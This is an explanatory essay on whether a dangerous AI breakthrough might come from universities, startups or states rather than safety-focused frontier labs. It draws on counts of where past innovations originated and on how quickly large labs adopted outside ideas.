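# Could a dangerous AI breakthrough come from outside the safety-focused frontier labs?

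## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to come about?

A few large companies train the most capable AI systems, and some of them publish rules for what they will do if a system turns out to be dangerous. The worry is that the idea behind the next, much more powerful kind of AI will come from somewhere else, such as a university group, a small startup or a government programme. Those groups may take fewer precautions, and their idea may spread too fast for anyone to control.

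### How developers build AI today

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths, called "weights". A training program feeds the network examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them, without anyone writing out the rules the network follows. Most of the best models use a design called the transformer, which has a mechanism for picking out the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that determine what a sentence means.

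The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. During pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This gives it broad but unrefined knowledge. Post-training then refines the model, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is right. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these "reasoning" models do much better on hard problems. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

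A paradigm is a basic way of building AI. Today's paradigm is the large language model, pretrained on text and then further trained by reinforcement learning. Some writers use the word for smaller changes. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), for instance, treats the turn from ever larger pre-training runs to reasoning as a paradigm shift, though a reasoning model is still a large language model. A breakthrough is a new method that makes AI much more capable, or much cheaper at the same capability. It may replace the current paradigm or only improve on it.

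Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI, measured in operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates how many chips five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Its central estimates are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, better known as xAI. These estimates are highly uncertain, and Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI.

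All five are frontier labs, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day.

Methods also improve, so the same performance takes less compute over time. This is called algorithmic progress, and it is usually measured by the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. If a new method does with $10^{24}$ operations what used to take $10^{25}$, its gain is ten. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of roughly tenfold progress a year for the field as a whole, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, and attributes much of it to better training data rather than better algorithms. For some methods, the gain grows with the amount of compute used. This puts a small group at a disadvantage, because such a method may look unremarkable on the machines it can afford.

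### Which labs count as safety-focused, and who disagrees

"Safety-focused lab" usually means a frontier lab that does substantial safety research and publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The term mostly refers to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Everyone else who works on AI is an outside developer, including academics, startups, other large companies and state programmes.

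There is some support for singling out those three. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators and put those three at the top. Their overall grades were only C+ for Anthropic and C for the other two, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). No company did better than C− on "existential safety", which concerns AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The index also found that all three, along with Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their systems approached a danger threshold. Having a framework doesn't by itself set a company apart, since twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

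The dispute is most heated over Anthropic, which has made safety part of its identity. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, says many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it shows that a careful developer can also succeed commercially. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* that it had signed a public statement against the company. The complaint is that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build AI that builds ever better AI, even though it warns about such AI itself.

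Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, raises a quite different objection in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, arguing that Anthropic's policies have always focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots do now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) and points out that a lab can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

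So "safety-focused" describes what a lab says and does about safety. It is no certificate that the lab is safe.

### The four claims

The worry sounds like a single thought, but it contains at least four claims:

1. The next breakthrough begins outside the safety-focused labs.
2. Its finders can use it before the large labs take it up, or else it spreads to many developers at once.
3. It pays off without the amount of compute that only a few possess.
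4. The people who use it first are less careful than the safety-focused labs would have been.

None of these conditions is absurd, but any one of them could be false while the others hold. The problem would then be different and usually milder.

For this worry to come about, an outsider would have to find the breakthrough, and the large labs would have to fail to copy it within weeks. If a safety-focused lab found it, the result might well be dangerous, but the danger would be that of the existing race between frontier labs, which people already worry about. If the large labs quickly copied an outsider's method, the outsider would lose control of what happened next. The finders of a method that works only on hundreds of thousands of chips would have to go to somebody who has them, who would then get a say in its use. A method that works on a few chips would avoid this dependence, and would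 also escape rules that identify dangerous AI by its size. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, a state bill on AI transparency, describes the developers it is concerned with as those who use an extraordinarily high amount of compute. A small group whose method needs little compute would not fit that description, however capable its system was.

The worry assumes that whoever makes the breakthrough will be less careful than the safety-focused labs. This may be wrong, either because those people are careful or because the labs are no more careful than anyone else. If the labs are no more careful, it hardly matters who makes the breakthrough first. Someone who shares the view that Adler reports has less reason to fear outsiders in particular, but no reason to be calmer about AI.

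The worry depends on four claims all being true. If each had a 60% chance and they were independent, all four would hold about 13% of the time. The 60% is made up, and the independence is doubtful. For example, a method that runs on cheap hardware also makes a head start easier, because the people who find it don't need to raise money or explain to a cloud company what they are doing. When claims support each other like this, multiplying their probabilities gives too low an answer. Even so, someone can find every claim plausible and reasonably think the whole unlikely.

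### Three scenarios that people run together

Not every version of the worry needs all four claims, and much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different versions.

In one scenario, a small group finds a new method, tells nobody, and builds a dangerously powerful system on its own before the large labs know there is anything to copy. In the extreme case, the system is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. This scenario requires strong versions of all four claims. The group's head start has to last until the system is finished, and the compute has to be within a small group's means. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that about one gaming graphics card would be enough.

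In another scenario, a university group publishes its idea and everyone adopts it. The idea has to spread fast, but the group needs no head start. Low compute is not strictly necessary either, though it affects how many can adopt the method. If the method is expensive, only a few rich companies and states will use it, but if it is cheap, there may be thousands of adopters. The claim about care is easier to meet, because one reckless adopter among many is enough. Even the outside origin matters less than it seems, since a method leaked from a frontier lab would spread in the same way. The scenario still concerns outsiders because academics normally publish, while frontier labs have largely stopped. Pilz and colleagues observe that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023.

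In the remaining scenario, a state develops the breakthrough in secret. This would require the breakthrough to originate outside the frontier labs, and the state to have a head start, which secrecy would protect, and to take less care than those labs. The method would not have to be cheap, because a government can pay for a large data centre or take one over. A state might instead steal the weights of a leading developer's best models, which would require no outside breakthrough. Pilz and colleagues list nation-states among those who may attempt such a theft.

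These scenarios should be considered separately because evidence for one can count against another. If most important ideas in AI turned out to come from academics who published them promptly, the publication scenario would be more likely, but the lone-group scenario would be less likely because a group that publishes gives away its head start.

### The opposing view: the most compute wins anyway

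Many people accept that ideas can come from anywhere but are not worried, because they think the developers with the most compute will be the first to exploit them.

Pilz and colleagues set out the reasoning in a simple model. A developer invests a sum of money $i$. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, $b = f_h(i)$, and algorithms turn the operations into performance, $p = f_a(b)$. Performance is therefore $p = f_a(f_h(i))$, and a better algorithm raises it for every developer who has that algorithm. A given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). Every budget, including the biggest, also buys more performance (the performance effect).

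As methods improve, the largest investor is the first to reach a new and dangerous capability. A mid-sized company reaches it later, and an individual later still, by which time the largest investor has moved on to something stronger. Costs can fall dramatically without changing this order. Better chips and algorithms cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Almost anyone could then afford that task, and those who could still spend $1,000 could take on more ambitious ones.

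The model assumes that everyone has equal access to the improvements, but in the lone-group scenario the outsiders keep their method to themselves. They then match the leader only if the method's compute-equivalent gain is at least as large as the leader's advantage in compute. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, used roughly half of its compute that year for research and training. That half is about 870 times the compute of a group with 1,000 H100s. If both sides put the same share into a single training run, and the gain is the same at every scale, the group needs an 870-fold gain to match OpenAI. At a tenfold improvement a year, this equals about three years of the entire field's progress, made all at once and in secret. If OpenAI learns the method, it gets the same gain, and the group is again at an 870-fold disadvantage.

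This is a strong argument, and it would take an unusual breakthrough to defeat it, but it has gaps. Pilz and colleagues note that the leaders' advantage shrinks wherever performance has a ceiling, because extra compute then helps them little while everyone else catches up. Also, "those with the most compute" need not be today's frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the top labs. An outsider with a convincing idea and rich backers might be able to rent a good deal of it.

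The most important gap in the argument for safety is that a company can be among the largest developers without being careful. xAI was among the five largest users of compute that Epoch AI counted, yet the Future of Life Institute's panel gave it a failing grade.

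## Where did past AI breakthroughs come from?

One way to judge whether the next AI breakthrough will begin outside the safety-focused labs is to look at where earlier ones began. People who do this get very different answers, largely depending on what they count and when they think an idea began. Companies build nearly all of the important AI models, so outsiders seem to matter little in a count of models. But many of the ideas in those models came from universities and lesser-known firms.

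### When does an idea begin?

Most ideas in AI develop in three steps. Someone proposes the idea, usually in a paper with small experiments. Next, someone shows that it works at a scale that is large for its time, and then a frontier lab puts it into a product. Different organisations often carry out different steps, sometimes years apart, so each can fairly say that the breakthrough happened there.

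Even the earliest statement of a method can be hard to find. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) looked for the earliest paper behind each of the main methods in large language models. One of these, pre-normalisation, rescales the numbers inside a network before each layer works on them, which helps keep the training of big models stable. The survey they started from credits a paper by two Facebook researchers, but Nvidia's researchers, who also used the method, cite OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT. Cottier and colleagues found no explicit mention of it in the BERT paper, and the GPT-2 paper cites an older paper on image recognition. They chose the Facebook paper because it was the earliest they could find that used the method in a transformer. They gave up on weight decay, a common way of keeping a network's weights small, after tracing it back to a mathematics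 paper from 1943.

Naming the institution is no easier, because researchers move and some have two employers. Cottier and colleagues count layer normalisation, another rescaling method, as Google's, although two of its three authors were at the University of Toronto and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked for both Toronto and Google. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, also came from Toronto. The publication database they used credited a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper to OpenAI, because one of its authors had since moved there, and Cottier and colleagues had to remove it by hand. Such moves are common. Eastwood, in *Study*, reports that about 70% of people with a doctorate in AI take jobs in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier.

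### Four well-known cases

The table splits up the origins of four methods that changed what AI could do.

| Breakthrough | First statement | First demonstration at scale | First frontier product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | OpenAI and Google, 2018 | Google Search, 2019 |
| Diffusion models | Stanford and Berkeley, 2015 | OpenAI, 2021 | OpenAI's DALL·E 2, 2022 |
| Learning from human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | OpenAI, 2020 | OpenAI's InstructGPT, 2022 |
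| Reasoning models | Google, 2022 | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI's o1, 2024 |

Some of these entries are open to dispute, and the disputes matter for the worry.

Google's transformer, which looks like the clearest win for a big company, built on earlier work centred on the University of Montreal. Earlier language networks read a text one word after another. A transformer relates all the words to each other at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. It does this through a mechanism called attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced for machine translation in 2014. Three years later, Google's team showed that a network could rely on attention without reading word by word. Cottier and colleagues also credit Google with the next step, transformers that learn by predicting text, which is usually associated with OpenAI's GPT models. They trace it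 to a 2018 Google paper on generating Wikipedia articles, and say OpenAI's contribution was to test how far the design would go.

Diffusion models, which generate images and video, are the best example of a breakthrough by outsiders. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture step by step until only noise is left, and the network learns to undo each step. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley proposed this in 2015, borrowing from the physics of how particles spread out. Rival methods gave better images at the time. In 2020 another Berkeley group used diffusion to produce sharp images, and a year later OpenAI used it to beat the best rival method on a standard test. Academics stayed involved for longer than usual. A few months after DALL·E 2 appeared, a university group in Munich and the startups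 Runway and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters.

By contrast, safety researchers developed the form of learning from human feedback that developers use today. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, a separate network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce outputs that the network scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, two labs that now count as safety-focused, published this version in 2017 and used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. They wanted a way to give AI goals that nobody can write down as a formula. There were academic forerunners, such as work at the University of Texas at Austin in the late 2000s in which people trained a program by rating what it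 did. The 2017 method also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, so a breakthrough by safety researchers can still speed up AI development.

The origin of reasoning models is harder to identify. Cottier and colleagues credit Google researchers with chain-of-thought prompting (2022), which uses the wording of a request to get a model to write out intermediate steps, but doesn't train it to reason better. That year, a team from Stanford and Google had a model write out solutions to problems, trained it on the ones that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. OpenAI's o1 was the first product to apply reinforcement learning to reasoning at large scale. OpenAI never published the full method, so nobody outside the company knows how much of it came from earlier papers.

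University researchers contributed to the early stages of all four methods, but the first frontier products all came from Google or OpenAI. Four cases is a small sample, and these are famous partly because large companies made them work, so the table would leave out any academic idea that no company picked up.

### A list made by rule

A better test is a list that someone compiled by a fixed rule, without knowing in advance whom it would favour. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) includes such a list, made to find out how much compute it takes to invent new methods. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The list starts from two strong open-weight models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose developers described their training in unusual detail.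 Barnett went through the reports on these models and three of their predecessors and listed the pre-training innovations that the developers had used, regardless of how often other researchers cited them.

Some of the 36 advances change the design of the network. Others are ways to prepare the text, spread training over thousands of chips, or do the same calculation with less memory. Barnett labels 29 as industrial and 7 as academic. Six are Chinese.

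Barnett does not sort the list by company, so the breakdown in the next table is a new count. It is based on where the authors are generally known to have worked. Not every paper was checked, so one or two items might belong in a different category.

| Origin | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Google, apart from DeepMind | 6 | Transformer, grouped-query attention |
| DeepMind | 1 | Chinchilla scaling laws |
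| OpenAI | 1 | Fill-in-the-middle training |
| Anthropic | 0 | |
| Meta | 6 | Fully sharded data parallelism |
| DeepSeek | 5 | Multi-head latent attention |
| Microsoft | 3 | ZeRO memory optimisation |
| Nvidia | 3 | Tensor parallelism |
| Other companies | 4 | Rotary position embedding |
| Universities | 7 | FlashAttention, AdamW |

Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together came up with 8 of the 36 methods, or 22%, one more than the universities. By this count, developers outside these four companies came up with more than three quarters of the methods.

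Even eight is a generous count, because it relies on applying the label "safety-focused" retroactively. All eight items are older than the three labs' safety frameworks, none of which was published before 2023. Six of the eight came from Google's own research groups, which were separate from DeepMind until 2023 and had no special reputation for caution. Google's researchers published the transformer openly, as academics do, so everyone got it at once. The count falls to two if only DeepMind and OpenAI are included, and rises to fourteen if Meta is added to the three labs because it also publishes a safety framework.

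### How far to trust the count

Barnett is open about the weaknesses of the list, and most of them make the safety-focused labs look less inventive than they are.

Developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3, and Barnett warns that the Chinese share is probably too high as a result. Meta's share is presumably too high for the same reason. Excluding all innovations from DeepSeek and Meta leaves 25, of which 8, or about a third, came from the safety-focused labs.

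The list also leaves out closed models, so it misses anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind invented and kept to itself. This omission seems to matter, because 12 of the 36 items appeared after May 2023 and none of those came from the three labs. The labs employ some of the best-paid researchers in the field, so they probably kept producing new ideas but stopped publishing them, which left Meta and DeepSeek unable to cite them.

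Also missing is post-training, which includes learning from human feedback and training reasoning models. OpenAI played a leading role in both.

One subset of the list is less exposed to self-citation. Barnett marks five innovations as used in both the Llama and the DeepSeek models, so two rival developers on different continents found them worth having:

- the transformer, from Google;
- byte-pair encoding, a way of cutting text into pieces, from the University of Edinburgh;
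- AdamW, a procedure for adjusting the weights, from the University of Freiburg;
- ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory needs over many chips, from Microsoft;
- rotary position embedding, which lets a network keep track of where each word stands, from Zhuiyi, a Chinese company that few people abroad have heard of.

Of the five breakthroughs, only the transformer came from a company that now has a safety-focused lab. Five examples prove little, but Zhuiyi shows that an obscure firm can matter. Its researchers published a method in 2021 that was later used in leading American and Chinese models.

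Counting items also wrongly treats them all as equally important. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on how much compute individual innovations save. Most of those whose benefit doesn't depend on scale gave a gain of less than 1.5 times, and only a handful approached or exceeded 2 times. It also describes long stretches of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. A tally that gives one point each to the transformer and a tool for splitting text therefore understates Google's contribution. Most of the 36 items are also poor evidence about who will produce the next change as big as the transformer, because nobody would have called them breakthroughs when they appeared.

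### An older count with a different answer

In a 2023 study, Cottier and colleagues gave the large labs far more credit. They picked out the key innovations from a survey of large language models and checked which ones the developers of the ten largest publicly documented models had adopted. Those models included Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Meta's first LLaMA. Of the 26 innovations credited to companies, 14 came from Google, 5 from OpenAI and 3 from Meta. The totals are 55, 19 and 13 if each innovation is counted once for every one of the ten models that used it.

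Google and OpenAI account for 19 of the 26 innovations on Cottier and colleagues' list, nearly three quarters, while all the safety-focused labs together had less than a quarter of Barnett's list. There are several reasons for the gap. Cottier and colleagues wanted to compare companies, so they left out innovations with purely academic authors, such as the widely used Adam optimiser. This inflates the labs' share and makes the list useless for comparing industry with academia. They also included post-training and prompting, where OpenAI and Google were strong, and counted some papers more than once. The general transformer design, its encoder-decoder form and its way of marking word positions are three entries from the same 2017 paper, and Google's Wikipedia paper supplies two more.

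Barnett's list tends the other way because it is full of engineering methods for running many chips together. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta are good at these methods, and a survey of ideas would mostly leave them out.

Cottier and colleagues call their choice of innovations, origins and models somewhat arbitrary. Their study also describes the field as it was in mid-2023, before DeepSeek played a part in it and when the leading labs had only begun to publish less. It is best read as a record of the years when Google's researchers published freely and everyone else built on their work.

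### Why a count of models looks so different

The most frequently quoted figures are about models, and companies make nearly all the notable ones. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, sorts the 95 notable models of 2025 by who made them, using a February 2026 copy of Epoch AI's database. Companies made 87, universities made one, and the two collaborated on five. Other kinds of organisation made the remaining two. The companies' share rose from 60% for 2023 to almost 90% for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025).

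Universities can still produce new ideas that don't appear in Epoch AI's database of notable models. The database includes only models that have been trained, so a purely theoretical proposal doesn't qualify. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page lists several ways for a trained model to count as notable: more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best result on a recognised test, historical importance, or a high training cost. That cost must be more than a million dollars or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Hardly any university can afford this, while a rich company can qualify this way without a new idea.

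The categories also hide small contributions. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, updated with Epoch AI's data in November 2026, counts a model as a collaboration only if universities and companies each supplied at least 30% of the authors. If one professor writes a paper with nine company engineers, the categories don't show the professor's involvement.

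Llama 3 shows how counting models can give a different result from counting ideas. A database of models lists it once, as an industry model from Meta, but the methods it uses include some from Edinburgh, Freiburg, Google, Microsoft and Zhuiyi. A count of models mostly shows who can pay for training, while a count of ideas shows who thought of something that others later found useful. The count of ideas is therefore a better guide to whether a breakthrough will begin outside the labs, though the count of models matters more for whether an outsider could use one before anyone else.

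Stanford HAI also looked at the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year and found that universities produced the most in every year from 2021 to 2024. The number from companies alone fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, while companies' share of notable models kept growing. Part of this is surely due to companies' new secrecy, since a company that publishes less will have fewer highly cited papers, whatever it has discovered. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even basic facts like the size of their most resource-intensive models or how long they trained them.

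### Industry against academia

The evidence supports the common view that the centre of AI research has moved from universities to companies, but less strongly than the count of models suggests. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) write in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* that academics led the early advances. Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams described backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each weight, at the University of California, San Diego and Carnegie Mellon. Academic teams still produced most of the best-performing models around 2012. By 2022, company teams produced 25 state-of-the-art models and academic teams produced 2.

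Universities have a larger share of Barnett's list, about a fifth. Their seven items are spread from 2014 to 2024, so academics were still contributing long after large training runs were out of their reach.

Liang and colleagues studied AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020, using how unusual each paper's combination of cited sources was as a proxy for novelty. In 2020 the median paper from a purely academic team scored 2.8 times as high as the median paper from a purely industrial one. Company papers were more influential, and those from 2015 were about 74% more likely than academic ones to end up among the most-cited tenth. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige.

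Most papers with unusual reference lists lead nowhere, but if the next paradigm is something today's labs consider a dead end, it will probably appear in papers like these. Neural networks were once dismissed in the same way, and they matured in universities during years when few companies wanted them. The lists of innovations are weak evidence about where a new paradigm would come from, because every item on them belongs to the current one or improves it. There are perhaps two precedents for a change of paradigm, deep learning, which came from academia, and the transformer-based language model, which came from a company.

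### Safety-focused labs against everyone else

Industry dominates AI development, but that is no reason to dismiss the worry about outsiders, because many companies are outsiders too. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, OpenAI had 19 notable models, Google 12 and Anthropic 7, for a total of 38 out of 95. Universities made about 1% of the year's notable models on their own, while all developers outside these three companies made about 60%. Most of those developers were companies, such as Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek.

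Barnett's list puts outsiders' share of ideas at 78%, while the study by Cottier and colleagues suggests closer to a quarter. The first figure is probably too high because it leaves out the labs' secret work, and the second is probably too low because it leaves out purely academic work. The true share for the past decade may be around half. This is a rough guess, but it is enough to say that a breakthrough from outside the three labs would fit a pattern that has held for as long as they have existed.

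Of the 28 items on Barnett's list from outside developers, 17 came from Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and DeepSeek, which all have large research teams and many chips, so the record doesn't support the usual picture of who the outsider would be. Seven came from universities and four from other companies, of which Zhuiyi is the most striking. None came from a government programme, though a secret one would be unlikely to appear in a list of published papers. All 28 are on the list because their inventors made them public, whereas the lone group in the most frightening scenario would keep its work secret.

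## How fast did large labs take up ideas from outside?

An outsider who makes a breakthrough has a head start only until the large labs use the method too. When the outsider publishes, a rough measure of how long that takes is the uptake lag, the time between an idea's publication and its first documented use in a large lab's system. The table gives the lag for seven ideas from universities and Chinese companies.

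| Idea | Originator | Made public | First documented use by a large lab | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | University of Toronto | October 2012 | Google's photo search, May 2013 | 7 |
| Attention | University of Montreal | September 2014 | Google's sentence parser, June 2015 | 9 |
| Rotary position embedding | Zhuiyi | February 2021 | Google's PaLM, April 2022 | 14 |
| FlashAttention | Stanford | May 2022 | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 |
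| Mamba | Carnegie Mellon and Princeton | December 2023 | Nvidia's Nemotron-H, April 2025 | 16 |
| GRPO | DeepSeek | February 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | 7 |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek | May 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 |

The median lag is nine months, and none is shorter than seven. The real lags were probably somewhat shorter, because a company usually describes a system only once it is finished, and its researchers must have picked up the idea well before that.

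Some entries are debatable. The date for rotary embedding comes from Barnett, but the English-language paper came out in April 2021, which would make the lag one year. Google's parser was a research project, not a product. Moonshot is a Chinese startup with much less compute than the frontier labs, so it counts as a "large lab" only under a broad definition.

### Why some ideas took longer

The five more recent ideas suggest that the lag depends on how much a lab has to rebuild.

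FlashAttention required the least rebuilding. Chips spend much of a transformer's attention step moving numbers between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. FlashAttention does the calculation in blocks, so fewer numbers have to move. *FlashAttention* (2022) reports training GPT-2 up to three times as fast as two standard implementations. Because the method doesn't change the result, nobody needs a large training run to check that it works, as Barnett points out about methods of this kind.

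GRPO is a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training program rewards each answer based on how much better it is than the group's average. Older methods needed a second network to estimate how good an answer should be. A lab can try GRPO on a model it has already pretrained. Alibaba documented using it seven months after it was published.

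The other three ideas change the network's design, so a lab would normally wait for its next pre-training run to adopt them. Rotary embedding rotates the numbers that represent a word by an angle that depends on the word's position, which lets the network detect how far apart two words are. Latent attention compresses the information the model stores about earlier words, which saves memory when it generates long answers. Uptake took 14 months for each of these two.

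Mamba took the longest to be adopted and changes the most about a model's design. It is a state-space model, which updates a fixed-size summary as it reads a text, whereas a transformer keeps a record of every word. Processing long texts this way takes much less computation, but the summary can lose details that the model needs later. Most developers have therefore built hybrids, which keep some attention layers. *The Key Handoff* (2026), a study of how hybrids retrieve information, cites Nvidia's Nemotron-H as one example. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) deals with converting existing transformers into hybrids, so that a lab wouldn't have to train one from scratch. Researchers were still working out how best to use Mamba more than two years after it appeared.

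Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. It also suggests that a large lab would take longer to adopt a new paradigm than a faster way of doing the same calculation, unless the paradigm was impressive enough for the lab to drop its other work.

### A quick case: AlexNet

In October 2012 a team from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The team's neural network, AlexNet, easily beat more traditional methods.

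Companies noticed at once. In the book *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes how Baidu, the Chinese search company, offered Hinton $12 million for the rights to the work. Hinton wondered whether it might be worth more, so he founded a company with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and held an auction from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old startup in London, bid by email. Google won and paid $44 million for the three-person company, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025). The University of Toronto announced the sale in March 2013 in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google*. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton split his time between the company and the university.

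Google's engineers also rebuilt the method. Rosenberg (2013) explains in *Improving Photo Search* that the image search team trained networks similar to the winning one, using software Google had already developed for training large networks. On the team's own test, these networks had twice the average precision of the other approaches it had tried. The team then adapted the method to about 1,100 categories that people might look for in their own photos, with 5,000 training images for each. In May 2013 Google announced that users could search their photos without labelling them first.

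By Rosenberg's account, the whole process took "just a little over six months". Google moved this quickly because the contest had left little doubt that the method worked, and because the company already had the computers and software to train such networks. Buying the inventors' company helped, but a company with similar computers and software could probably have copied the method from the published paper.

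### A slow case: attention in Google Translate

Google was already working on neural translation when the Montreal team introduced attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). A network that Sutskever and others had built at Google read a sentence, encoded its meaning as a fixed-length list of numbers, and wrote the translation from them. Schuster recalls in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* (2017) that this method broke down on long sentences. Attention solved the problem by letting the network look back at every word of the original.

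Google's researchers soon tried attention on another task, working out the grammatical structure of sentences (Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues, 2014, *Grammar as a Foreign Language*). In the revised version of June 2015, they report that a network trained on only 40,000 sentences scored below 70 out of 100 without attention and 88.3 with it. Five such networks together matched a specialised program. Two of the researchers, Hinton and Sutskever, had come to Google through the AlexNet purchase, so that deal also gave the company people who could recognise the next good idea from outside.

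Even so, Google Translate kept using its old phrase-by-phrase method for another 15 months. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) write in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that neural translation at the time was slow, handled rare words badly, and sometimes left out part of the sentence.

The translation project began in September 2015, a year after the Montreal paper. The team taught the network to split rare words into pieces and made the system penalise translations that skipped part of the original. Speed was a serious problem. Schuster says the system took ten seconds per sentence at first, but better algorithms and Google's own AI chips cut this to 0.2 seconds in two months. The first results on Google's real translation data came in February 2016.

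Le and Schuster (2016) announced on 27 September, in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, that Google's new neural translation system was handling all of the company's Chinese-to-English translations, about 18 million a day. In a comparison on simple sentences, it made 60% fewer errors on average than the old system. Schuster says that Google had expected the launch to take three years, and that it took 13.5 months.

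The lag was 24 months measured to the product, and at most nine months measured to research. The research lag is the better guide to the risk from outsiders, because Google spent much of the extra time making the system cheap and fast enough for a service with a huge number of users. An outsider who wanted one very capable system for private use could skip most of that work, and so could a large lab that wanted to catch up.

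### How the ideas got in

The simplest way for a large lab to pick up an outside idea is to read about it in a paper. The large labs keep up with academic work, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes, and anyone could read about attention and rotary embedding. A lab can also wait for somebody else to test an idea. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an open-source language model, explains the choice of rotary embedding by "positive prior experiences" with it. The model's builders, volunteers from the group EleutherAI, had already used the method in a model called GPT-J in 2021. Google's PaLM, which *Transformer models* (2023) lists as using rotary embedding, came out in 2022.

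Mamba's history was similar. The Israeli startup AI21 Labs released Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and a transformer, in March 2024, more than a year before Nemotron-H. In both cases, a small group adopted other outsiders' work within about four months, before any large lab had documented doing so. A careful lab therefore can't count on being first to use what an outsider publishes.

Copying code can be quicker than working from a paper, because the lab doesn't have to work out the small decisions that the paper leaves out. Stanford researchers released FlashAttention as free software, and Meta used part of it in LLaMA.

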